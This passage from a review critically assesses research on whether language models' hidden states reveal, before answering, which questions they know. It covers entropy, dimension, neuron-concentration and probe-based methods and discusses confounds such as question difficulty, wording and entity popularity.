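*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the direct test. It gave ten models 96 questions about the Harry Potter novels as the known class and 100 questions from TOFU, a dataset about 200 authors invented by GPT-4, as the unknown class. None of the models answered any of the TOFU questions correctly. For Harry Potter, the paper relies on earlier findings that most models remember the books. The models read each question followed by its correct answer (teacher forcing), and each hidden state is an average over all the tokens in both.

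The researchers stacked the hidden states of a class as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and computed an entropy:

$$S_2(Z) = -\log_2 \operatorname{tr}(K^2), \qquad K = \frac{ZZ^\top}{\operatorname{tr}(ZZ^\top)}$$

If the rows are centred, $2^{S_2}$ is the participation ratio from the previous section. However, this formula does not subtract the mean, so the offset that all hidden states share counts as one of the directions.

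On the plain hidden states, $S_2$ was higher for the invented authors in all ten models, by 0.117 on average. Since $2^{0.117} \approx 1.08$, the hidden states for invented authors filled about 8% more directions by this measure.

Even this small gap may not come from knowledge. All the Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world, while 100 random TOFU questions should cover about 80 different authors. Questions about one subject share names and vocabulary, so their hidden states should lie closer together whether or not the model knows the answers. A fairer comparison would spread the known questions over about 80 real authors. Peleg and colleagues also inflated the gap by measuring it at the layer where it was largest.

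To remove the effect of wording, the paper replaced the names in each text, so that Harry Potter became Alex Ryden and Hogwarts became Crystal Academy. It then subtracted the hidden state of the altered text from that of the original. On these differences the gap in $S_2$ grew to 0.804, which means about 1.7 times as many directions for the invented authors. But the subtraction creates a new problem, because the same few replacements recur throughout the Harry Potter questions, while each TOFU author gets a different one. The Harry Potter differences should therefore share a direction even in a model that was never trained on the books. The paper also compared Star Wars questions with TOFU, but the Star Wars questions come from a single fictional world too.

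The largest effects in the paper come from another measure. Peleg and colleagues split each class into ten batches, averaged the differences within each batch, and compared the directions of the ten averages using their squared cosines. By this measure the two classes were 21.5 standard deviations apart. This measure tests whether the differences in a class share an average direction, which a covariance leaves out, so it doesn't show how widely they spread around that average. With one fixed layer, 80% of the way through each model, the effect was only 1.65 standard deviations. In an appendix table that varies the number of batches, it was 0.49 for the same ten batches (p = 0.30).

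Peleg and colleagues wanted to detect knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express. They trained three models to stop giving facts about a subject (called unlearning), then tried to recover the facts. Over about 45 training runs, worked examples in the prompt recovered less from models whose batch averages were more scattered (a rank correlation of −0.51). Steering recovered more from models whose differences had a higher $S_2$ (+0.48). If a compact shape simply meant that the knowledge was still there, both correlations should have been negative. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the two methods recover knowledge in different ways, but haven't tested this.

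### Distance from other answers and questions

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) tried an earlier version of the idea in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They expected true answers to resemble natural human text and so to lie on a lower-dimensional surface. They expected false answers to mix the human wording of the prompt with content the model made up, which would raise the dimension.

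Two Llama-2 models wrote answers to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. For each answer, the researchers estimated the local dimension around a hidden state by applying the Levina–Bickel formula to the distances to its 500 nearest neighbours, with a correction for uneven density. They treated a low estimate as a sign that the answer was right. The average AUROC was 0.746 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.764 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.694 and 0.736.

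These results concern right and wrong answers the model had already written, so they don't show whether the same signal exists when it has read only the question. It is also unclear whether the signal reflects dimension. If many points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a straight line and one more lies at 10, the distances from that point to the others run from 9 to 10. These distances are so nearly equal that the formula gives a dimension of about 19, although a line has only one dimension. Each estimate in the study uses 500 neighbours out of 2,000, a quarter of the data, so a wrong answer could get a high value just because it lies far from the rest. And because right and wrong answers served as each other's neighbours, the method doesn't measure the dimension of either class.

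Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, measured distance directly, and did so before the model answered. The score of a prompt with hidden state $h$ is

$$1 - \cos(h - m,\ c)$$

where $m$ is the average over all prompts in the run and $c$ is the average of $h - m$ over the answerable prompts of the same type. A high score means that the prompt lies in a different direction from the answerable ones. The method needs examples of answerable prompts but none of unanswerable ones.

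Du built the test from matched pairs, changing one element of an answerable question to make it unanswerable. For example, "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" became "What is the last Fibonacci number?", and a question about the currency of Japan became one about the currency of Atlantis. The p-values in the table give the chance of an equally large gap in average distance if the labels were assigned at random.

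| Type of prompt | Pairs | AUROC (Llama, Qwen, Mistral) | p-value (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.84, 0.78, 0.83 | below 0.0001 for all |
| Python code | 30 | 0.77, 0.82, 0.80 | 0.11, 0.008, 0.16 |
| Factual | 10 | 0.69, 0.66, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.57, 0.36 |

The AUROCs are inflated because each answerable prompt is included in the average it is compared with, which pulls the average toward that prompt and lowers its score. The p-values avoid this bias because Du recomputed the average each time the labels were shuffled. For factual prompts in Llama, half of the random labellings gave a gap at least as large as the real one, so an AUROC of 0.69 is about what chance would produce with ten pairs. The same bias probably explains why the Python AUROCs are close to those for mathematics although only one of the three results is significant.

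There is good evidence of a signal for mathematics but none for factual questions. Du argues that the factual test was large enough because ten pairs were enough to find the effect in mathematics. That only makes an equally large factual effect unlikely, and the test could easily have missed a smaller one.

The mathematical signal may also come from odd wording rather than from whether the question has an answer. The gap was largest in layers 2 to 5, very early in the network, and the hidden states were averaged over every token, so an unusual phrase such as "the largest prime number" would affect them directly. Du acknowledges that the unanswerable prompts may be unusual as text. A few of them also aren't strictly unanswerable. For example, "What is 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter?" has an answer that changes as astronomers find more moons.

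### Task type, documents and prompt length

In Du's study, the type of task affected the hidden states more than answerability did. Mathematical, factual and Python prompts formed separate clusters, and 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematical prompts lay closer to the factual cluster than to the mathematical one in all three models. A method that relies on the overall shape of the activations therefore risks detecting the type of prompt rather than whether it is answerable.

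Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, make this objection to hidden-state methods in general. They had a model answer questions with and without retrieved documents, then plotted its last-layer hidden states using t-SNE, which draws neighbouring points close together on a plane. The points separated by whether the prompt included documents, but not by whether the answer was right.

The hidden states may still contain information about correctness, because a plot of this kind could easily hide a low-variance axis that separates the classes, like the third axis in the previous section's worked example. This problem is worse for methods without a trained classifier, which have no labels to identify that axis.

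Documents can also change what a model can answer, as they did when Kadavath and colleagues added an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A signal that changes with the documents is a problem only when the documents don't help. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, that Llama 3.1-8B got wrong even with documents. The rank of the activations across a prompt's tokens still had a correlation of 0.59 with the prompt's length, so two sets of questions could differ in effective rank only because the prompts in one set are longer.

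Their alternative uses gradients. A gradient shows how to change each weight of the model to reduce some measure of error (a loss) most quickly. The authors treat it as an estimate of what the model would need to learn to answer the question. They compute it for one weight matrix in the feed-forward block of each layer, the part of the layer that researchers most often associate with stored facts. If $h$ holds the activations inside this block, with one row per token, and $\Delta$ holds the error signals that reach the block's output, then the gradient is

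$$g = \Delta^\top h$$

Every row of $g$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $h$, so the gradient lies within the subspace that the activations span. Wang and colleagues write the gradient in terms of those rows and obtain

$$C_g = C_h^{\dagger}\,(h\,g^\top g\,h^\top)\,C_h^{\dagger}, \qquad C_h = hh^\top$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalized inverse. If no token's activations are a combination of the other tokens', this simplifies to $C_g = \Delta\Delta^\top$. The final measure divides one effective dimension by the other:

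$$\text{rank ratio} = \frac{\operatorname{srank}(C_g)}{\operatorname{srank}(C_h)}, \qquad \operatorname{srank}(C) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the largest singular value of the matrix, so singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank (srank) of 2. The ratio compares the number of directions the error signals spread across with the number the activations spread across. A longer prompt tends to raise both numbers, and dividing one by the other cancels much of the effect. On the same HotpotQA questions, the correlation with prompt length was 0.36 for the gradient's stable rank and 0.18 for the ratio.

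Before the model has answered, there is no answer from which to compute a loss, so this version of GRADE computes the gradient from the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. It therefore draws on the uncertainty of the output as well as on the internal activations. It also requires training a probe, which uses the ratios from all layers to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Across three models and six datasets, it had the best result in 19 of 36 settings. But the ranks describe the tokens within one prompt, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that known questions as a class occupy few dimensions.

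### Concentration over neurons

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) also analyzes one prompt at a time, but uses the activations for a single token. The study tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Its hypothesis was based on an analogy with physics, where a wave in a disordered material can be confined to a small region or extend throughout. Similarly, recalling a fact might activate a small set of neurons, while making one up might spread activity over many.

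Each model received 504 prompts about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. An invented athlete might be called Roman Lewandowicz, a name similar to that of the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The prompts were in Polish and all took the form "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence.", with "What is" for cities.

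At the last token of the prompt, the study recorded the activation $a_i$ of every neuron in a layer's feed-forward block and computed each neuron's share of the total squared activation:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

It then computed two measures of concentration, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the spectral entropy $S$:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

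Four equally active neurons have an IPR of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one neuron has 70% of the squared activation and the other three have 10% each, the IPR rises to 0.52 and the entropy falls to 0.94. The effective number of active neurons, $1/\mathrm{IPR}$, falls from 4 to about 1.9.

These measures apply the effective-rank formulas to neurons instead of principal components, and they don't measure the dimension of a subspace. If each known question activated a single, different neuron, each activation would be as concentrated as possible, but the known questions together would span as many dimensions as there were questions. If all known questions produced the same pattern over thousands of neurons, varying only in strength, each activation would be widely spread, but together they would lie on a single line. A high AUROC for these measures is therefore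 possible whether known questions occupy a low-dimensional or a high-dimensional subspace, and even if known and unknown questions occupy the same number of dimensions.

The table gives the AUROC for athletes, using the better of the two measures at the best layer. The last row compares right and wrong answers about famous athletes. It gives a range wherever more than one definition of "right" left at least eight athletes in each group.

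| Contrast | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous or invented | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.972 |
| Famous or obscure | 0.989 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Obscure or invented | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.824 | 0.806 |
| Right or wrong answers (famous only) | 0.698–0.716 | 0.735–0.748 | 0.703–0.777 | 0.681 |

The AUROC for separating famous from invented names was between 0.95 and 1.00 in all four groups. The study repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and measure, 10,000 times with shuffled labels, and only 5% of these runs exceeded about 0.71. When it chose the layer on half of the athletes and tested on the other half, the AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97. The separation is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 42 names per class.

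Invented names might stand out simply because they are strange strings of letters. Token count alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68. But the activation measures also separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly, even though all of those names are real. They separated obscure from invented names much less well, which suggests that strangeness contributes something but can't explain most of the result.

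The study replaced any AUROC below 0.5 by one minus its value, so the figures don't show whether famous or invented names produced the more concentrated activity. The figures also depend on how the study treated a few very large activations. It capped the largest 1% of values, the most favourable of four settings tried on the smallest model. Under every setting, at least one layer reached an entropy AUROC of about 0.9. But at the layer used for the paper's main results, the AUROC was 0.731 without a cap and 0.509 with a cap on the largest 5%.

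The study also computed an effective rank across the tokens of each prompt. This is closer to a measure of dimension than the other two, but it was much less reliable. Its AUROC for famous against invented athletes was 0.94 in one model and between 0.67 and 0.74 in the other three. Some of that separation may come from invented names having more tokens on average, given the correlation with length that Wang and colleagues found.

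A linear probe on the hidden states separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Probes trained on one group of people worked almost as well on another, but a probe trained on cities had an AUROC of only 0.637 on athletes in the 7B model. Part of this drop came from the change in the question's wording from "What is" to "Who is". When writers and cities had the same wording, a probe trained on writers had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on cities. A probe trained on cities had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.98 on writers, so the wording doesn't explain the whole drop.

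### Familiar names and correct answers

The smallest Bielik model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones about as well as the largest did, but its answers about the famous ones were much less accurate. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* sampled five answers about each athlete and used another language model, Claude, to grade the answers about the famous ones. Under lenient grading, which allowed harmless omissions, the 1.5B model got all five answers right for 6 of the 42 famous athletes, the 4.5B for 16, the 7B for 24 and the 11B for 33. Under strict grading, the counts were 0, 2, 10 and 19. Many of the errors were invented achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

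A measure of factual knowledge should separate the famous athletes a model describes correctly from those it makes things up about. The AUROCs for this contrast, in the last row of the table, were 0.68 to 0.78, hardly better than those from shuffled labels on a test with twice as many names. The trained probe did little better overall. It reached 0.929 in the 11B model, but that model gave wrong answers about only nine athletes. In three of the eight usable comparisons, the probe scored below the result from a single shuffle of the labels. The measures respond to entity familiarity, but the study found no reliable sign that they respond to knowledge of particular facts.

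Semantic entropy seemed to do the opposite. With five answers per athlete, it separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.83, but right from wrong answers with 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, the right-or-wrong comparison differs from the one in the table because it includes all 126 athletes, 84 of whom are obscure or invented. The models had little chance of describing those 84 correctly, so semantic entropy could do well partly by detecting unfamiliar names. In the 11B model, it separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.93. A fair test would compare both methods on the famous athletes alone.

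The difference between familiar and unfamiliar names rarely led the models to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, although two thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented athletes. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have reduced refusals. But Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, received the same prompts and refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

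## Evidence from probes that read only the question

Trained probes use labelled questions, so they can find a low-variance direction that the measures above would miss. Several studies have trained probes on hidden states computed before the model answers, and most predict the model's success better than chance. It is less clear how much of their accuracy comes from information about the model, since a question's difficulty or how well known its subject is would also help predict the outcome.

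### The "answerability subspace"

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, made an early claim that this kind of information occupies a subspace. They gave three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters a question and a passage that sometimes didn't contain the answer. The material came from the reading-comprehension datasets SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue (whose questions require combining several facts). For Natural Questions, they made a question unanswerable by pairing it with the most similar wrong paragraph from the same article.

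For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. Its input was the last-layer hidden state of the first generated token, which they treat as coming after the model has encoded the question and before it decodes the answer. They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions flagged as unanswerable that really are) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged).

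| Dataset | Models' own answers | Probe on last layer | Flagging every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.37–0.46 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06–0.22 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.82 |
| MuSiQue | 0.07–0.17 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.57 |

The models usually answered anyway, although a simple classifier could tell from their hidden states that the passage didn't contain the answer. When the prompt mentioned that a question might have no answer, the models' own F1 rose to between 0.54 and 0.92. The last column, calculated from the number of unanswerable questions in each test set, shows that F1 can be misleading. In the Natural Questions test set, 69% of the questions are unanswerable, so flagging every question as unanswerable gives an F1 of 0.82, and the probe's 0.86 is a modest improvement.

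The evidence that probes transfer between datasets has the same problem. A probe trained on one dataset did worse on the other two, but still much better than a probe on the model's first layer, which should contain no information about answerability. Slobodkin and colleagues concluded that the probes had found an abstract answerability subspace that doesn't depend on the dataset. But the first-layer probes had F1 scores between about 0.15 and 0.48. Flagging every question would score higher than that on all three datasets, so doing better than the first-layer probes is weak evidence of transfer.

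The paper uses "subspace" to mean that a linear classifier can separate the two classes. It didn't measure how many dimensions the separation needs, and a linear classifier uses only one direction. The other evidence was a set of plots of the first three principal components. Answerable questions formed one group, and unanswerable questions that the model recognized as unanswerable formed another. The unanswerable questions that it answered anyway fell between the two groups. The plots used three axes for convenience and don't show that the classes are confined to three dimensions.

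The researchers also erased the linear information about answerability from one model's hidden states as it began its answer. The model's F1 at recognizing unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 0.50 to 0.31. Its rate of exact answers to the answerable questions also fell, from 87% to 82%, so part of the effect may have been general damage to the model.

Whether a passage contains the answer doesn't depend on the model, so a probe for answerability may work very well without any information about which facts the model has stored. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, make this objection to a different dataset, in which the unanswerable questions are philosophical or personal, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?". The label is the same for any model or person, so a classifier can succeed by understanding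 the question.

### A direction that predicts correct answers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used labels that depend on the model, marking each question by whether the model answered it correctly. Six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered open-ended questions by greedy decoding after three worked examples. The researchers took the hidden state from just before the answer and projected it onto the difference between the mean states for correctly and incorrectly answered questions. They set zero at the midpoint between the two means, so a positive score means the state is on the side of the correctly answered questions.

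A layer was chosen for each model using 10,000 TriviaQA questions that were not used again. AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off about halfway through the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers then estimated the direction from other TriviaQA questions and tested it on held-out trivia and five other datasets. For comparison, they trained two classifiers on embeddings of the questions instead of the model's hidden states. Each embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's text. One classifier was a logistic regression and the other used boosted decision trees, a more flexible method. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models, with all three methods trained only on TriviaQA.

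| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Embedding, logistic regression | Embedding, boosted trees | Models where the direction was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 | 0 of 6 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.52–0.62 | 6 of 6 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.61–0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.38–0.51 | 6 of 6 |
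| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.59 | 5 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.53–0.56 | 2 of 6 |

A direction learned from trivia predicted which arithmetic questions a model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.8 or higher. This is hard to explain if the direction tracks only the rarity of names. But the direction could still be tracking difficulty, since the questions ranged from "What is 5 plus 2?" to products of three-digit numbers.

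On GSM8K, the direction trained on trivia questions was barely better than guessing. Choosing a new layer for this dataset raised the AUROC only to between 0.55 and 0.68, and training on more trivia questions didn't help. A direction trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of test problems correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. So the hidden states contain some information about success on these problems, but mostly along a different direction. The examples in the prompt gave only the final number, and the models solved between 11% and 44% of the problems, so the result may not apply to models that write out their reasoning.

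A probe can predict success on complex tasks when it is trained on the same kind of task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a linear probe on 444 programming problems, using the hidden state at the last prompt token. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 in predicting whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Prompt length is a crude measure of difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that the probe detects much beyond difficulty.

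Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also estimated a separate direction from each dataset. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly perpendicular to one another, except those for cities and notable people, which were also closer to the trivia direction. The researchers suggest that some of these directions reflect dataset-specific cues that happen to correlate with correct answers. In that case, adding more datasets would add more directions, and the number of dimensions needed to separate known from unknown questions would depend on the choice of questions.

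The trivia direction needed little data. The paper describes performance with about 160 questions as robust, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. It presents this as strong evidence that the signal is linear. The result also suggests that most of the variation in the hidden states probably lies in far fewer directions than the model's 4,096 dimensions. If each class varied equally along all of them, and a direction estimated from unlimited data had an AUROC of 0.80, a difference of means estimated from 160 questions would reach only about 0.54. But this calculation concerns the spread of both classes together, so it doesn't show that known questions are more compact than unknown ones.

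Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer. These questions scored lowest, below those the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also measures confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, so the probe was partly learning to predict when the model would decline. We would expect this pattern if the model used the direction to decide whether to answer, but it would also appear if the decision depended on something else correlated with the direction.

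### Asking the model whether it can answer

Chen and colleagues avoided training a probe by using the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether it could answer. If $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the model's output weights for the two words, then

$$P(\text{Yes}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})^\top h\right)}$$

This is also a linear readout along one direction, but the direction comes from the model's own output weights rather than from labelled questions.

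The full method, Internal Confidence, takes a weighted average of this probability over all layers and the last several tokens. The weights are greatest at the last token of the last layer and fall off in proportion to $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance in layers or tokens from that position. In Llama-8B, averaging raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.554 for the final state alone to 0.687.

| Dataset | Phi-3.8B | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B |
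|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.719 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.607 | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| GSM8K | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.668 |

On TriviaQA, these figures are lower than the trained direction's 0.73 to 0.83. The studies used different models, prompts and grading, so the gap is only a rough guide to what training adds. On GSM8K, Internal Confidence did better in the two larger models than the trivia direction did in any of the six models it was tested on, perhaps because Internal Confidence doesn't rely on a direction learned from another kind of question. But it had no clear advantage there over predictive entropy, a standard uncertainty measure that the researchers adapted to work before the model answers. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.661 in Llama-8B and 0.664 in Qwen-14B.

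The method's main advantage is speed. For Qwen-14B on GSM8K, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that need one or more written answers took between 10 and 181 seconds. The slower methods had AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.685. However, the method's scores aren't reliable as probabilities. On TriviaQA, confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 26 percentage points in the two larger models.

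### Difficulty

If a probe detects only question difficulty, a classifier that reads the question text should do just as well. On TriviaQA, boosted trees that read only the question did better than the hidden-state direction in all six models. An AUROC of about 0.8 on trivia is therefore not evidence by itself that a probe has detected anything about the model. The hidden states could still contain information beyond difficulty, since the direction is a difference of means, which is a much less flexible classifier than boosted trees.

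Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues rely instead on transfer. The direction did much better than the embedding classifiers on people, cities and arithmetic, so they argue that it must detect something beyond the question's surface meaning. The result supports their argument, but the direction may transfer better partly because it is simpler. On people, cities and medals, the logistic regression also transferred better than the trees in every model, although both used the same embeddings. A flexible classifier can fit more of the peculiarities of TriviaQA, which makes it less accurate on other datasets. The comparison would be fairer if it included a difference of means computed from the embeddings.

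Seo and colleagues estimated the contribution of the question with a sentence-embedding model of only 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to have stored many facts but can represent a question's topic and form. A classifier on its embeddings predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The highest figure was for ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions. Llama answered nearly everything correctly in some of ParaRel's subject areas and almost nothing in others, so the classifier only had to recognize the subject.

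To remove this shortcut, they split ParaRel so that no subject area appeared in both the training and test sets. The AUROC of the question-only classifier fell from 0.826 to 0.576, while that of a small neural network on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The gap between them grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Removing yes-or-no questions, which a model can often guess, had a similar effect on HotpotQA. The hidden states seem to carry some information specific to the model, but it accounts for much less of the original AUROC than a comparison with chance would suggest. The difference in AUROC is only a rough measure of this information, and a stronger question-only classifier might narrow the gap.

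*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a probe that read hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, so its input included more than the question. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. But in comparisons across questions, the hidden states had no advantage over a fine-tuned language model that read the same text.

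*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) has the most detailed controls. Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that read only the question. One used the question's words, another used features such as length and any year mentioned, a third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a label for expected difficulty. The reported margin is the probe's accuracy minus that of the best of the four. Because the probe's accuracy comes from its best layer, a margin of a couple of percentage points could arise by chance.

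On Kazei's set of 784 questions, the margin for predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly was 2.4 points. Among the 153 obscure questions about events before the model's training data ended, it was −2.5 points. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate signal, but it gives no evidence of one.

Llama 3.2 3B was very different. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the margins were as follows:

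| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

The margin on PopQA for the larger Qwen3-4B was only 5.8 points, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when Kazei excluded refusals. This check matters because Kazei had counted refusals as wrong and Llama refuses far more often than Qwen, so the probe might have been predicting refusals. Llama's probe also transferred between datasets without retraining, keeping 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B lost theirs.

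Kazei suspects that the difference comes from training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently but wrongly, and the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar step. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. Testing it would require training the same model with and without the refusal training.

### Popularity

Even a probe that outperforms every predictor given only the question's text might be detecting how familiar the model is with the entities in the question, which would predict correct answers fairly well. A text classifier can't fully control for this, especially a small one that hasn't learned which names are famous.

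The most extreme scores reported by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fit this explanation. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also had one of the highest scores, although the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest scores among the correct answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the scores as confidence, and a model might well be more confident about famous people. These few examples can't distinguish confidence from familiarity, since both would rank Darwin and Milne highly.

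Kazei restricted the test to obscure questions, which removes much of the variation in how famous their subjects are. Llama's margin on these questions was 12.3 points, but the range of results included zero when Kazei resampled the questions. The results on PopQA and TriviaQA are much stronger, but those datasets include both well-known and little-known subjects. The probe's successful transfer between the two datasets would be expected if it detects familiarity.

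A better test would compare questions the model can answer with questions it can't answer about the same person, so that the name is equally familiar in both groups. To rule out general difficulty as well, researchers could repeat the comparison that Kadavath and colleagues made with fine-tuned models, this time training a probe on each of two unaltered models and checking whether it gives higher scores to the questions that only its own model answers correctly.

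## Evidence from counting the dimensions

Most of the probes described so far use one direction by design, so they can't show how many directions the signal needs. Cho and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to count them by varying the number of dimensions available to a classifier. But they compared right and wrong answers rather than known and unknown questions. The other studies in this section also classify answers or statements.

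### A sweep from 1 to 32 dimensions

Cho and colleagues used 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. They fed the supplied answers to the models (teacher forcing) and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then ran PLS with 1 to 32 components, trained a classifier on the resulting scores and tested it on held-out questions.

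Each question contributes one right and one wrong answer, so the two classes don't differ in anything that depends only on the question, such as its difficulty or how famous its subject is. These properties can't explain the separation between the classes, as they could for a probe trained only on questions. But whether the model knows the answer also depends only on the question, so it can't explain the separation either. The number of dimensions found here may therefore not apply to known and unknown questions.

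The table gives the AUROC for each model. The last column is for a logistic regression on the whole hidden state.

| Model | 1 component | Best number of components | 32 components | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) | 0.621 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 0.747 | 0.790 (3) | 0.676 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 0.750 | 0.791 (3) | 0.673 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.895 (4) | 0.813 | 0.93 |
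| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.873 (8) | 0.810 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.817 | 0.861 (3) | 0.751 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.919 (5) | 0.881 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5) | 0.843 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) | 0.849 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.895 | 0.931 (2) | 0.890 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 | 0.95 |

AUROC peaked at 2 to 8 components in every model, and at 5 or fewer in all but one. Adding more components then lowered it, by 0.137 in the smallest model and 0.012 in the largest. Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness occupies a subspace of two to eight dimensions.

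### Overfitting beyond the peak

Their main argument is that the fall shows the extra directions contain only noise, because if the signal were spread across many directions, adding dimensions would at worst make no difference. But when data are scarce, overfitting tends to produce the same rise and fall in PLS however many dimensions the signal has, and each training set here has only about 1,300 answers.

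The full-width probe suggests that overfitting is the better explanation. It uses every dimension, so it would do worst if extra dimensions were harmful in themselves. Instead, it beat the best PLS subspace in nine of the 11 models. Its training penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting without discarding any dimension. In GPT-2, it scored 0.80 against 0.76 for the best subspace. That gap alone could be an artifact, since GPT-2 with eight components scores 0.720 in one of the paper's tables and 0.757 in another, but an artifact is less likely to explain the result across nine models.

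The results also became less stable with more components. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of the AUROC across the five test portions rose from 0.003 with one component to 0.034 with 32. Cho and colleagues say that the later components add estimation variance.

The location of the peak also varies. In a second sweep on Qwen2 7B, with slightly different settings, the TruthfulQA peak moved from 5 components to 12. The same sweep peaked at 3 components on SciQ, 5 on FEVER (claims to check against evidence) and 2 on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). On SciQ the peak was only 0.004 higher than the result with one component, a difference too small to establish how many dimensions the signal has.

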